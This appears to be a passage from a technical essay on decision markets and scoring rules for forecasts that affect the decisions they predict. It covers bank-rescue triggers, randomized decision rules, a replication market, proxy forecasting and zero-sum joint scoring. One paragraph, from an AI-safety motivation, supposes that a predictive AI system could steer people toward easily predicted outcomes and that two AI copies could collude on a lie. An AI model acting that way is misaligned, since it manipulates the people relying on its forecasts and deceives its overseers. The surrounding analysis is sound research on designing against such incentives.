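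The critic has shown, as Dynomight had already argued, that putting the market in charge is not enough by itself, but has not shown that futarchy is bound to fail. Hanson's account holds where closing prices reflect everything that affects the decision. This is most plausible for a well-funded market with a fixed closing time and few secrets, and least plausible for a thinly traded market on a large question about which many people each know a little. Hanson thinks the bias is rare overall. He bases this on diagrams of the ways a company's value with its executive could be related to its value without him. The bias does not reverse the advice in most of the diagrams, but he gives no evidence there about which of them resemble real companies. He says he hopes to run laboratory experiments.

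### A forecast that cannot be right

Conditional markets at least produce a separate forecast for each action. A trigger often depends on a single forecast of what will happen, and forecasters then have to account for the action that their forecast sets off.

Suppose a bank has a 60% chance of failing without help and a 10% chance if the government rescues it. The government has promised a rescue if a prediction market puts the chance of failure above 50%. No price can then be correct, because any price above 50% triggers the rescue and makes the true chance 10%, while any other price means no rescue and a true chance of 60%. If traders sell from 60% down to 10%, for example, they prevent the rescue that would have made 10% correct. In Othman and Sandholm's markets, by contrast, correct prices existed, but traders could profit by moving away from them.

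Economists have proposed triggers of this kind. *Self-Destroying Prophecies* (Birchler and Facchinetti, 2007) discusses a suggestion that supervisors intervene whenever a bank has to pay investors more than a set premium over the government bond rate. If the limit is 5 percentage points and intervention always makes the bank safe, investors will never demand 5 points, because they know a premium that high would trigger intervention. The supervisor therefore never steps in, and the bank may fail. Supervisors have been reluctant to bind themselves in this way, and one in Switzerland told Birchler or Facchinetti, "I do not need a spring gun."

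Central banks face the same difficulty if they set policy by other people's forecasts. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy*, Bernanke and Woodford (1997) considered a central bank that adjusts its policy to keep private inflation forecasts on target. They found that this is typically inconsistent with a rational expectations equilibrium, in which everyone's forecasts are correct on average given what everyone else is doing. If the policy always succeeded, forecasters would predict the target every time, and the central bank could learn nothing from their forecasts about what it needed to do to succeed. Bernanke and Woodford concluded that central banks must ultimately rely on their own model of the economy, although private forecasts may still contain useful information.

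Birchler and Facchinetti found that a graded response can avoid the paradox. Their supervisor always does enough to halve a bank's chance of failure. When the market price implies a 3% chance, the supervisor infers that it would be 6% without help and acts to bring it down to 3%, as investors expected. Under the same policy, the bank with a 60% chance of failing would trade at 30%, and one with an 80% chance would trade at 40%, so doubling the price gives the original risk. This works because a riskier bank remains riskier after the supervisor has acted. If the supervisor reduced every bank's risk to zero or any other fixed level, all prices would be the same and nobody could infer the original risks from them.

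The drawback is that the supervisor has to leave dangerous banks fairly dangerous. A modest intervention may also be unavailable. Birchler and Facchinetti note that publicly visible measures, such as removing a bank's managers, attract criticism and may frighten depositors, however mild the measures are. A supervisor who wants to avoid these reactions will do nothing until the risk is high and then do a lot at once, which brings back the jump that caused the trouble.

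### One price with two meanings

A decision maker who has some information of its own may be able to use a sharp trigger. In *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) worked out how much information it needs. Their model covers both boards and bank supervisors, and assumes traders know the company's true condition while the decision maker has only a rough estimate.

In this version of the earlier example, the board's intervention still adds $10 a share, but the market trades ordinary shares instead of conditional contracts. Forcing out a chief executive brings directors conflict and damages their reputations. One estimate cited by Bond and colleagues equates this personal harm to 5.6% of the company's value on average. Directors therefore want to act only if the shares would be worth less than $70 without a change. If traders expect this, a share price of $75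 could mean either that the shares are worth $75 without a dismissal, or that they are worth $65 and a dismissal is about to add $10.

If the board's own estimate is never wrong by more than $4, the board can tell the two companies apart. It will estimate a company worth $65 at between $61 and $69, and one worth $75 at between $71 and $79. If the estimate can be wrong by $8, the board could estimate either company at $70, and would then have to treat them alike. At least one of the prices must then be wrong, just as with the bank. In general, the largest possible error has to be smaller than half of what the intervention adds, or $5 here.

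When the decision maker knows too little, the model has no equilibrium. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown in trade, in which dealers refuse to quote prices for some companies because they would lose money at any price. So the market cannot replace the board's own investigation, even though every trader in the model knows exactly what the company is worth.

They examined several other remedies:

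- A decision maker whose estimate is only just good enough may act too often if it watches the share price, and too rarely if it watches the price of the company's debt. Watching both removes these errors.
- Publishing its estimate before trading begins also removes them, since traders can then work out what it will do. Neither measure helps if the estimate is too poor.
- It could open a further market on whether it will intervene. A share price of $75 together with a high price for "dismissal" would point to the $65 company.
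- Committing in advance to a rule based on the share price does not solve the problem.

None of this applies when the action hurts the security's holders. If a supervisor protects depositors by selling off a bank's assets cheaply, shareholders lose. Bad news and the expected response both push the share price down, so a lower price always means a weaker bank. The supervisor can therefore infer the bank's condition from the price even if the supervisor's own information is poor. This makes a price trigger safer for a liquidation than for a rescue.

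Some evidence suggests that real prices behave as the theory predicts. Birchler and Facchinetti cite a 2001 study by DeYoung, Flannery and others, which found that when examiners gave a financially troubled bank an unexpectedly poor rating, investors demanded a smaller premium on its bonds, apparently because they expected the supervisor to step in. Bond and colleagues cite two more studies, in which bond prices tracked a bank's risk only weakly when government support was more likely. Other research has found that the prices of bank securities contain information that supervisors lack, but Birchler and Facchinetti warn that this evidence comes from a period when supervisors probably did not react much to prices. Prices could become less informative once supervisors rely on them.

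### Who gains by moving the price

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody tries to distort the forecast. But when a forecast triggers a decision, people who would benefit from that decision have a reason to distort the forecast. In a bank rescue, most of the benefits go to the bank's own creditors and shareholders.

A sounder bank might have a 30% chance of failing without a rescue and a 10% chance with one. The trigger is still 50%, so the correct price is 30 cents and no rescue follows. A creditor is owed $100 million and will get nothing if the bank fails. A rescue would raise her chance of repayment from 70% to 90%, which is worth $20 million to her. She can trigger it by buying contracts, which pay $1 if the bank fails, until their price passes 50 cents. If the price rises steadily, she pays an average of about 40 cents for contracts that are worth 10 cents after the rescue. At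 a loss of 30 cents each, she could buy more than 66 million contracts before her losses exceeded her $20 million gain.

Other traders would normally correct such a price, but here those with large positions would rather leave it where she put it. Someone who sells her a contract at just over 50 cents gains about 40 cents if the rescue goes ahead, but only about 20 cents if further selling pushes the price below the trigger and prevents the rescue.

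A speculator with no prior interest in the company can profit from the same kind of feedback. In 2008, Itay Goldstein and Alexander Guembel described how a short seller, who borrows shares and sells them hoping to buy them back for less, can gain by discouraging a firm from investing. The firm's managers watch its share price for signs of what investors know about a planned project. The short seller knows nothing about the project, but the managers can't tell his sales from those of an informed investor.

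Suppose a firm's shares are worth $120 if it goes ahead with a project and $100 if it doesn't. A trader sells shares until the price has fallen from $120 to $104, receiving $112 on average. The managers take the fall as bad news and cancel the project. The shares are now worth $100, so he buys them back and makes $12 on each. His unjustified sales are profitable only because the managers responded to the price. If they had ignored it, the shares would have been worth $120 and he would have lost $8 on each.

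This manipulation does not work in reverse. A speculator who buys shares without information may encourage the managers to invest more, but if the extra investment is a mistake, it reduces the value of the shares he now owns. Goldstein and Guembel saw this difference as an argument for restricting short sales.

Managers do seem to respond to prices in this way. Bond and colleagues cite evidence that managers consider the market's reaction to a planned acquisition when deciding whether to cancel it. A firm can protect itself by responding less. If the managers had cancelled only half of the project after the fall, the shares would have been worth $110, and the short seller would have made $2 a share instead of $12. Bond and Goldstein (2015), in *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, similarly conclude that governments sometimes do best to commit to limiting their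 reliance on market prices.

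## Choosing studies to replicate: decisions made partly by lottery

The energy company can stop its last trader from lying by making its choice partly at random. Chen and colleagues proved that honest forecasting is her best strategy if the company gives every project some chance of being chosen, whatever the forecasts, and divides her score by the probability it gave the project it builds. Dividing the score this way also gives her a strong incentive to forecast the projects that are rarely chosen. Hanson's rule of rejecting 5% of changes at random also uses a lottery.

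Suppose the company builds the project with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time. As before, the market puts solar's chance of a profit at 2/3 and wind's at 2/5, and the last trader agrees about wind but believes solar's chance is 1/3. If she is honest, the company will build solar only one time in twenty, but it will then multiply her solar score by 20. Before that multiplication, her correction earns an average of 2/9 of a unit when the company scores it. She therefore expects 1/20 × 20 × 2/9 = 2/9 of a unit from being honest, or $200 at $900 per unit, compared with nothing under the old rule.

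She now loses money, on average, by claiming that wind has no chance. Her claim makes solar the likely choice, but the company now divides her solar score by 0.95, so she still expects $200 from it. The company also has a 5% chance of building wind, in which case it multiplies the loss on her false forecast by 20. That adds an expected loss of $288, leaving her $88 worse off than if she had not traded.

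The same thing happens with any odds. Let d be the probability that the company builds wind, and let W and S be the average scores that her wind and solar forecasts would earn if the company could always score both. Her expected payment is

d × W/d + (1 − d) × S/(1 − d) = W + S.

The probabilities cancel, so on average she earns what she would earn in two separate markets that always paid out. She can still influence the decision, but she gains nothing by doing so. A strictly proper scoring rule makes her true belief her best forecast in each market. Later traders can't change her expected payment, however far they move the forecasts.

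Chen and colleagues compare the company to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If she is more likely to mark some questions than others, students will concentrate on those. To prevent this, the assistant must be willing to mark any question and give more weight to the ones she rarely marks.

### Why every option needs a chance

The formula works only with full support, because the company would have to divide by zero for an option that had no chance of being chosen. No other formula would help, because traders who disagreed only about that option would expect the same payments, as Ann and Bea did.

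As an exception, a company that consults only one expert can rule out an action after certain forecasts. But Chen and colleagues showed that some tiny change to any such forecast would put the action back in the lottery, and they doubt that the exception has much practical use.

A small lottery without adjusted payments would not make honesty pay better than lying. If the company built the worse-looking project 5% of the time, the trader would earn an average of $10 (5% of $200) by being honest. If she lowered wind to just under 33⅓%, she would have a 95% chance of being scored on solar, worth $200 on average, and a 5% chance of being scored on wind, which would cost her $8 on average. On average, the lie would earn her $189.60. Without larger payouts, the company would have to build the worse-looking project about 49% of the time before honesty paid better than this lie.

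### What the lottery costs

Solar's chance of a profit is 1/15 lower than wind's, and the company builds solar one time in twenty. The lottery therefore lowers the company's chance of a profit by 1/300, or a third of a percentage point, whereas the lie would have lowered it by 1/15.

The lottery does more harm when the other option is worse. If solar were certain to fail, a 5% lottery would lower the chance of success by two percentage points. If one option could bankrupt the company, even a small chance of taking it might be unacceptable.

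The company can use the lottery less often, but then it must multiply the scores by a larger factor. Before any multiplication, the trader's solar correction earns her $600 if solar makes a loss and costs her $600 if it makes a profit.

| Chance of building solar | Cost in chance of profit | Solar score multiplied by | Most she can win or owe on solar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.33 points | 20 | $12,000 |
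| 1% | 0.07 points | 100 | $60,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.007 points | 1,000 | $600,000 |

In an earlier paper, Chen and colleagues proved that if the chance of choosing an action can get arbitrarily close to zero, there is no limit to what the decision maker might have to pay. They recommend choosing the best action as often as the budget allows. In this example, a company that could pay at most $30,000 would have to give solar a 2% chance. The average payment is $200 at any of these odds, so a company with a bigger budget can choose the best action more often without raising its expected payment.

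The trader also needs enough money to cover a large loss. With a 5% lottery, her honest forecast gives her a 1 in 60 chance of owing $12,000. The proof assumes that she cares only about her average payment, but many people would refuse that risk for an average gain of $200.

### Keeping to the draw

If the draw picks solar, the company has to build a project it now thinks is worse, and it may owe a trader $12,000 for doing so. It will be tempted to ignore the draw. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that traders may not believe a promise to take a worse action.

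Even a little doubt that the company will honor the draw brings back the trader's incentive to manipulate. If she suspects it will build the better-looking project when it dislikes the result, she does better by lowering wind to just under 33⅓% unless she is more than 96% sure that it will keep its word. A public draw run by an outsider would be more convincing than a promise.

The company can choose the odds after seeing the final forecasts, as long as traders trust it to give every option a chance of being drawn. But it must set the odds before the draw and use the same odds to calculate the payments.

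### Stakes and second trades

The proof assumes that the trader doesn't care which project the company builds. If she did, the lottery would do little to deter her from lying. Lowering wind to just under 33⅓% costs her $8 on average and raises solar's chance from 5% to 95%, so she gains from the lie if having solar built is worth more than about $9 to her. The larger payouts don't prevent this, because they only restore the incentives of an ordinary forecasting market, where a small lie loses her little money.

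The proof also assumes that she won't trade again. If she does, she may still gain by misleading the others first, as in an ordinary forecasting market. Chen and colleagues argue that the market will still reveal everyone's information eventually if what traders know about solar is unrelated to what they know about wind. They leave open what happens when the two are related, as they would be if both projects depended on the future price of electricity.

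### The same idea with ordinary contracts

Most people in prediction markets trade contracts and never see a scoring rule. Wang and Pfeiffer showed how to get the same average payments from contracts. The company keeps the money bet on the rejected project instead of refunding it, and pays more than $1 for each winning contract. If solar had a 5% chance of being chosen, a winning solar contract pays $20. A contract on an event with probability p, given solar, is then worth 1/20 × p × $20 = p dollars, so its price still serves as a forecast.

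To lower solar's forecast from 2/3 to 1/3, the trader buys contracts that pay if solar makes a loss. At $900 per unit of the quadratic score, she needs 1,200 contracts at an average price of 50 cents, which cost $600 in total. Her average gain is $200 under either system, but the possible results are very different.

| | Company builds wind (95%) | Solar makes a loss (3⅓%) | Solar makes a profit (1⅔%) |
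|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | $0 | Gains $12,000 | Owes $12,000 |
| Contracts | Loses $600 | Gains $23,400 | Loses $600 |

A buyer of contracts can't lose more than she has paid, so the company doesn't have to chase her for a debt. But the company can't limit its own risk in advance. A gambler could buy equal numbers of contracts on solar making a profit and on solar making a loss. Each pair costs $1, leaves the forecast unchanged and pays $20 if the company builds solar. A gambler with 100,000 pairs would pay $100,000 and collect $2 million if the draw picked solar.

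Wang and Pfeiffer suggest that outside insurers could take on this risk by selling such pairs. The insurers would only break even on average, so they would presumably want a fee. The company could instead buy contracts from the traders, which would limit its losses but mean that traders might owe money again.

### Programs that learn to forecast

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) compared random and deterministic rules using computer programs that learned to forecast by trial and error. In each round, the decision maker chose between two urns, each either red or blue, and the goal was to choose a red one. Two-thirds of the balls in a red urn were red, compared with one-third in a blue urn. The forecasting programs took turns drawing a ball from one of the urns and revising the previous forecasts. They had no instruction to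 be honest and adjusted their forecasts only to increase their scores.

The random rule picked the urn with the better forecast 90% of the time and the other urn 10% of the time, and divided the scores by those probabilities. Groups of 3 to 15 programs learned to produce almost the same forecasts as a perfect calculation based on all the balls, and did as well as a single program that saw every ball. The decision maker still got fewer red urns than it could have, because it picked the urn with the worse forecast 10% of the time.

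Under the deterministic rule, the decision maker always took the urn with the better forecast. A program forecasting alone usually still learned to be honest, although lying would have earned a higher reward. In other runs, a program that drew a red ball from one urn gave an accurate forecast for that urn and understated the other urn's chances, so the decision maker was more likely to choose the urn the program knew something about.

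No program learned the equivalent of the solar trader's lie, which is to understate the better option's prospects after bad news about the other. The lie has to be large, because one too small to change the decision loses money. The programs learned by making small adjustments, so they had trouble finding it. A person could work it out in a few minutes, which makes the programs' honesty poor evidence of how people would behave.

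When three programs forecast in turn under the deterministic rule, the first learned to exaggerate the chances of both urns, probably because of the bias that Dynomight described with coins. The first program is scored only on the urn that looks better after the others have added their information, and that urn is more likely to be red than the first program's own ball suggests. The other two programs corrected the exaggeration, so the final forecasts and decisions were about as good as under the random rule. But the first program earned most of the reward, whereas under the random rule all three earned similar amounts.

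### Forty-one experiments

Scientists replicate a published experiment by running it again with new participants to see whether they get the same result. This is expensive, so they have to choose which studies to repeat. In *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) used a market to make most of that choice. Their co-authors included Yiling Chen and Thomas Pfeiffer, who had worked on the theory.

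The candidates were 41 social-science experiments run on Mechanical Turk and published in *PNAS* between 2015 and 2018. The traders were 162 researchers who had a PhD or were studying for one, most of them in psychology or economics. Each received 100 tokens, worth $50, to trade shares in whether each result would replicate. An automated market maker started every price at 50%. The traders made 4,412 trades over two weeks in November 2021.

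Traders knew in advance how the organisers would choose. The 12 studies with the highest final prices and the 12 with the lowest would be replicated, along with two drawn at random from the remaining 17. Each correct share paid one token for the 24 studies at the extremes and 8.5 tokens (17/2) for the two random ones, because each study in the middle had a 2 in 17 chance of selection. Shares in the other 15 paid nothing.

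If the organisers had paid one token for every correct share, information about a study priced in the middle would have been worth only 12% as much as information about one priced at the extremes. Traders would have had a reason to neglect studies in the middle or to push their prices towards the extremes. With the larger payment, a share in a study with a 60% chance of replicating was worth 0.6 tokens on average, whatever its final price.

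On average, the replications used 3.5 times as many participants as the original studies. A replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

| Studies | Average market forecast | Successful replications |
|---|---|---|
| 12 highest prices | 86.6% | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| 12 lowest prices | 29.6% | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| 2 chosen at random | Not reported separately | 0 of 2 |
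| All 26 | 58.5% | 14 of 26 (54%) |

The overall rate is close to that in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). That paper applied 13 measures of success to a newer set of replications and found rates between 28.6% and 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

The prices contained information, though Holzmeister and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive because the sample was small and they had set a strict standard of proof. The correlation between price and result was 0.51, lower than the 0.67 the researchers had expected. The market did little better than an earlier survey in which the same people gave estimates without being paid for accuracy. The average survey answer had a correlation of 0.48 with the results and a Brier score of 0.202, compared with the market's 0.188. An organisation that only wanted to know which studies were doubtful could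 have used the survey alone.

The result also depends on how one defines success. Under another test, a study replicates if the new effect is close enough to the original, given the uncertainty in both. By this standard, only six of the 12 studies with the highest prices replicated, compared with nine of the 12 with the lowest. A small, imprecise original study passes this test easily because many results are compatible with it. Traders had no reason to predict this outcome, since the organisers paid them for predicting statistical significance.

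### How well the market fitted the theory

The market met the theory's main conditions. Every study had some chance of selection whatever the prices, and the payments made up for the differences in those chances. The organisers had registered the rule publicly before trading began, and they carried out all 26 replications, the last almost two years later.

Holzmeister and colleagues could also keep to the draw more easily than an energy company could, because replicating a study from the middle of the list is not a mistake in the way that building the worse power project is. They point out that studies with prices near 50% may be the most useful to replicate, because researchers would learn the most from the results. With 26 places to fill, they could fill two by lottery and use the market to choose the other 24, whereas a company that can build only one project has to leave either the whole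 choice to chance or none of it.

Other conditions did not hold. The average trader made 27 trades, and one made 185, so traders had opportunities to mislead others and then trade again. Some may also have cared which studies the organisers chose, because they worked in the same fields as the original researchers.

A trader who wanted to spare a friend's study from replication could have tried to move it out of the bottom 12. Suppose its correct price was 40% and she raised it to 50%. This would have taken about 18 of her 100 tokens, and she would have lost two tokens, or $1, on average. If this moved the study into the middle group and nobody moved the price back, its chance of replication would have fallen from 100% to 12%.

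There is no sign that anyone manipulated the market, but the experiment could not show whether the larger payments prevented manipulation. To test that, the organisers would have needed to compare it with a second market on the same studies, with ordinary payments and no random choices.

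## Rules that need no lottery: paying for results, forecasting proxies and opposing two forecasters

A lottery keeps forecasters honest, but it sometimes makes the company build a project that everyone thinks is worse. A company that won't accept this can still get honest advice by changing what it pays for or what it asks people to forecast.

Othman and Sandholm began with a single expert. She believes that action A has a 50% chance of success and action B a 25% chance, and the decision maker will take whichever she rates higher. He pays her a logarithmic score, which is the logarithm (to base 10 in their figures) of the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. If she is honest, he takes A and her expected score is log 0.5, or −0.30. If she claims that A has only a 20% chance, he takes B and her expected score is 0.25 × log 0.25 + 0.75 × log 0.75, or −0.24. Lying raises her expected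 score because B, which will probably fail, is easier to forecast than A, which is equally likely to succeed or fail.

The Brier score has the same flaw. An honest forecaster's expected loss is 0.25 on A and about 0.19 on B, and would be zero on an action certain to fail.

### A bonus for success

Othman and Sandholm's repair is a rule that treats success and failure differently. If the expert gives the chosen action a probability p, she receives 1 − (1 − p)² if it succeeds and −p² if it fails. If she really believes the chance is q, her expected payment is

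q[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − q)p² = q² − (p − q)².

The penalty for misreporting is the same as under the Brier score, but an honest expert now expects to earn q², which rises with the chance of success. She expects 0.25 from A and 0.0625 from B, so steering the decision maker to B would cost her three-quarters of her expected pay.

The rule amounts to a Brier score plus a bonus of 1 for success, and the bonus has to be that large. With a bonus of one half, an honest expert would expect a score of q² − q/2. That is zero for an action certain to fail and −0.04 for one with a 40% chance of success, so she would rather recommend the certain failure.

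The rule does not remove the incentive to manipulate a decision market. The bonus is included both in a trader's own score and in the score she pays for the forecast she replaced, so it cancels. The last trader in the solar example therefore still gains by steering the company to solar.

### A share of the profit

Chen and colleagues describe a scheme that needs no forecast. The company offers one expert a percentage of the profit and asks her which project to build. If she gets 1%, and expects wind to make $10 million and solar $8 million, she expects to earn $20,000 more by recommending wind. The company can follow her advice every time, and it never has to score a claim about the rejected project.

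They also found that any decision maker who wants the highest expected value can use schemes of this kind, but one who prefers a random mix of two actions to either action alone can't. A mayor, for example, might think it fairer to toss a coin between two districts for a new school than to choose one. No payment formula pays the expert more, on average, for recommending the coin toss than for recommending whichever district earns her more, so she has no reason to recommend the toss.

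A company might also want to know what to expect from the project it is about to build. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied how much the company can learn from an expert without giving her a reason to recommend a worse project. They found that, apart from degenerate cases, the payment must be affine in the utility obtained. In effect, the expert's report determines how many shares in the result she holds, which can't be a negative number, and the price she pays for them.

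Othman and Sandholm's rule has this form. Reporting a probability p is equivalent to buying 2p shares, each of which pays $1 on success, for a total of p² dollars. The price per share starts at zero and rises steadily to p dollars as the expert buys. An expert who believes the chance of success is 40% therefore buys 0.8 of a share at an average price of 20 cents, paying 16 cents for an expected payout of 32 cents. She stops buying when the price reaches 40 cents, which reveals her forecast.

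When there are more than two possible results, her purchase reveals only the expected value. Suppose one project will certainly make $10 million and another is equally likely to make nothing or $20 million. Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that the company cannot strictly reward her for revealing which kind of project it is getting, even if it badly wants to know. If the safe project earned her more than the risky one, she would still recommend the safe project when it was going to make slightly less than $10 million, and following her advice would lower the company's expected earnings.

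Their example shows how a misapplied Brier score could lead to very bad advice. The best action leads to one of several equally likely outcomes, while another action is certain to lead to a bad one. With ten possible outcomes, and a version of the score in which higher is better, an honest forecast earns 0.1 for the best action and 1 for the action that is certain to end badly.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) proved that the company can add an accuracy bonus if it knows that its options are far apart, as long as the bonus is too small to change the recommendation. Suppose any two projects differ by more than $2 million in expected profit and the expert gets 1% of the profit. Recommending the worse project then costs her more than $20,000, so the company can safely offer up to $20,000 for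 an accurate forecast of the chosen project. The company has to be sure of the gap without knowing which project is better, which Boeken and colleagues think is plausible for a bold marketing campaign or a risky operation.

They also propose a correction for decisions that produce many results, such as building ten similar wind farms. The company penalizes the expert by the squared gap between her forecast and the actual success rate, minus an estimate of how much of that squared gap is due to chance. If she forecast 50% and six of the ten farms succeed, the squared gap is 0.01 and the estimate of chance variation is about 0.027, so she receives a small reward. On average her penalty is the square of her error, however unpredictable the action is. This removes her incentive to steer the company to a predictable project but gives her no incentive to steer it to a good one.

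### Several experts with shares

Paying several people in shares is harder. Oesterheld and Conitzer considered experts whose colleagues' information doesn't rule out any view about which action is best. No expert can then be allowed to profit if the project goes badly, so the company has to ban short selling. This means pessimists can only decline to buy, whereas an ordinary market relies on them to sell.

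The company also can't pay experts according to how much they change its mind. Two findings that lead an expert to expect the same profit must earn her the same amount, even if one overturns the company's choice and the other confirms it. An expert with 1% of a project that makes $10 million collects $100,000 whether or not she told the company anything new. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest setting each expert's share in advance, based on what the company would pay for access to her information.

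The expert's share of the profit also has to outweigh anything else she stands to gain. *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs* (2026) examines what happens when the company doesn't know how large that other interest is, as may be the case when a manager forecasts the value of her own budget.

### Forecasting something the company will see anyway

In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) ask people to forecast a proxy instead of the results of the rival actions. In their example, a company must choose which of two product lines to produce, and it has a private signal, such as a test result, about one of them. Experts forecast that signal instead of the product's success. The company can score them against the signal whichever line it chooses, so nobody can raise her score by influencing the choice.

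Suppose each line has an even chance of success, and every signal, including the company's, is right two times in three. One expert gets good news about line A, which raises its chance of success to 67%. The chance that the company's own signal about A is good rises only to 56%, and this is the chance she forecasts. A second expert gets good news about line B and forecasts a 56% chance that the company's signal about B is good. The company's signal about A turns out to be bad, which breaks the tie, and it chooses B. The first expert loses money this time, although her forecast was worth making on average. The second earns nothing, because the company has no signal about B. If she had known beforehand that it would have none, she would have had no reason to forecast B carefully.

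The incentive weakens quickly as the proxy gets worse. The table shows how it varies with the accuracy of the company's signal, for an expert whose news raises a product's chance of success from 50% to 67%.

| Signal is right | Her forecast of a good signal | Average reward, compared with forecasting success itself |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% | 100% |
| 90% | 63.3% | 64% |
| 67% | 55.6% | 11% |
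| 55% | 51.7% | 1% |

The company can multiply the payments to compensate, but this also multiplies the expert's wins and losses on each forecast. It also has to know how accurate its signal is to interpret the forecasts. Suppose it thinks the signal is right 67% of the time, but the true figure is 90%. An expert who believes the chance of success is 67% will give a forecast of 63.3%, and the company will read that as a 90% chance.

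Multiplying the payments can't reward experts for information that the proxy misses altogether. If the proxy comes from a trial in one city, an expert who knows that a competitor will launch a better product next year earns nothing for saying so.

A company without a signal can obtain one from an expert. Wang and Pfeiffer suggest giving one adviser a share of the profit in return for her signal, and having the other advisers forecast it. Alternatively, the company could ask two experts for their signals, reward them for agreeing, and use earlier tasks to penalize blind agreement. Both versions fail if the people supplying the signals collude with each other or with the forecasters.

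In a simulation of the basic version, three forecasting programs and a program playing the company learned by trial and error. After about five million rounds, the company chose as well as a calculation that used every signal. Wang and Pfeiffer leave tests with people to future work.

### Two forecasters in a contest

In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) still asks for a forecast of each action's outcome, but has two or more forecasters compete. With two forecasters, each receives her own score minus the other's, so one's gain is the other's loss. For each action, the decision maker believes the more favourable forecast, then takes the action that looks best.

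Suppose Ann and Bea both know that A has a 50% chance of success and B a 25% chance, and the decision maker uses the Brier score. If Ann alone claims that A has a 20% chance, he believes Bea and takes A, and Ann expects to lose 0.3² = 0.09. If Ann claims that B has a 60% chance, he takes B, and she expects to lose 0.35², or about 0.12. If both put A at 20%, he takes B and they break even. But Bea could then gain 0.09 by reporting 50%, because he would take A and her forecast would be more accurate than Ann's.

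Neither forecaster gains from steering the decision maker to an action that is easier to forecast, because doing so raises both scores equally. Hudson proved that in every equilibrium, meaning a set of forecasts that no forecaster could gain by changing alone, the decision maker takes the best action and every forecaster predicts its full range of possible results honestly. A share of the profit cannot strictly reward honesty about that full range.

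Forecasts of rejected actions can still be wrong, but only within limits. If B's true chance were 40%, Ann could not safely put it below 30%, because Bea could then claim just over 50%. The decision maker would take B, and Bea's forecast would be closer to the truth than Ann's.

With two forecasters, the decision maker can average their forecasts instead of believing the more favourable one, provided his preferences meet a standard condition that expected-value maximisers satisfy. With three or more, averaging may fail because one honest forecaster can't always outweigh several who understate the best action's prospects. Hudson's remedy is to occasionally leave a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average.

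Hudson also proved that no other kind of payment can do this if it treats all outcomes alike. Othman and Sandholm's single-expert rule is exempt because it pays more for success, so the decision maker must build his preferences into the payment.

### When the forecasters know different things

The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities. Without that assumption, the solar problem can return even if nobody lies. Suppose Ann believes solar has a 2/3 chance of making a profit and Bea correctly believes it has a 1/3 chance, while both give wind 2/5. The company believes Ann and builds solar, and Bea expects to win (1/3)² = 1/9 of a unit from her. Averaging their forecasts wouldn't help, since it would put solar at 1/2. If Ann had put solar at 45%, the average would have favoured wind by less than a percentage point, and Bea would have gained by understating wind's chance.

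This is a serious limit for an organisation that wants to pool forecasts, since it consults several people because they know different things. Hudson calls it the main open theoretical question.

Hudson's experiments offer some reassurance, but only in a toy setting. Programs learned to forecast eight actions with eight possible outcomes, and their training took account of how each forecast affected the choice. Programs that trained alone became more accurate about the chosen action but less accurate overall, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under the zero-sum rule, both accuracy and results kept improving. Training under this rule also corrected programs that had already learned to manipulate. It worked best when the two forecasts came from slightly different versions of the same program, so that the forecasts differed slightly. However, the decision maker in the main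 experiments had some chance of choosing any action, so those experiments did not directly test a decision maker who always takes the best one.

Collusion is a further risk. Two forecasters can't increase their combined score, but they lose nothing by telling the same lie, since each breaks even just as she would by being honest. On the panel of twenty, a lie by all the members at least cost them a few dollars. Here a small bribe from the maker of action B could be enough if Ann and Bea trust each other. Either could profit by breaking the agreement, which discourages collusion, but less so if they expect to work together again.

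Hudson's interest in the problem comes from AI safety. One proposal for using very capable AI systems safely is to have them only predict and leave the decisions to people. A system rewarded for accuracy in training might then steer people towards whatever is easiest to predict. Two copies of one system come closer than two human experts to having the same information, which suits the theorem, but they may also coordinate on a lie more easily.

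### One to advise and one to predict

A simpler arrangement has one person recommend an action and another forecast its result. The adviser receives a share of the result. Once the recommendation is fixed, the forecaster makes her forecast and receives an ordinary proper score. She can't influence the choice, so she has no reason to distort her forecast, and the two don't need to have the same information. Oesterheld and Conitzer give a similar example, in which the company always follows one expert's recommendation when she has one, and can therefore pay the other by the Brier score. In *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) also propose separating roles, for AI agents that may act without approval only if they report enough confidence.

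Hudson objects to paying an adviser by results because the decision maker must specify what counts as a good result, which can be very hard. But the decision maker then only has to judge the result that occurs, whereas in Hudson's contest they have to compare forecasts of everything that might happen under each action, which may be harder still. The contest does have an advantage for someone who cares about more than the average result, such as a company that would give up some expected profit to avoid a small chance of bankruptcy.

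Splitting the jobs does little to pool information, because a forecaster who knows that the recommended project will fail can warn the company only after the choice. The company could show her forecasts to the adviser first, but then she could influence the recommendation and would again have a reason to steer it towards the project she finds easiest to predict.

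## A marketing manager forecasts the value of her own budget

Unlike the trader who lied about wind, a marketing manager who advises her company on its advertising budget cares what the company decides, because she will spend the money. The company asks her anyway, since nobody else knows as much about the subject. Drug regulators do much the same when they seat experts with industry ties on advisory committees. In an example from Boutilier, a member of a hiring committee may misstate the chance that a candidate will take a job elsewhere, so that the committee makes its offers in the order that suits her favourite candidate.

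### Advice that costs nothing to give

Most companies ask the manager for a forecast and don't pay her for accuracy. Economists call this cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without penalty and the listener cannot check. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that a biased adviser in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in.

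Suppose the best advertising budget is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1 million, and only the manager knows the figure. The company's loss is the square of the gap, in millions of dollars, between the budget it sets and the best one. The manager's loss is calculated the same way, except that she wants $100,000 more than the best figure.

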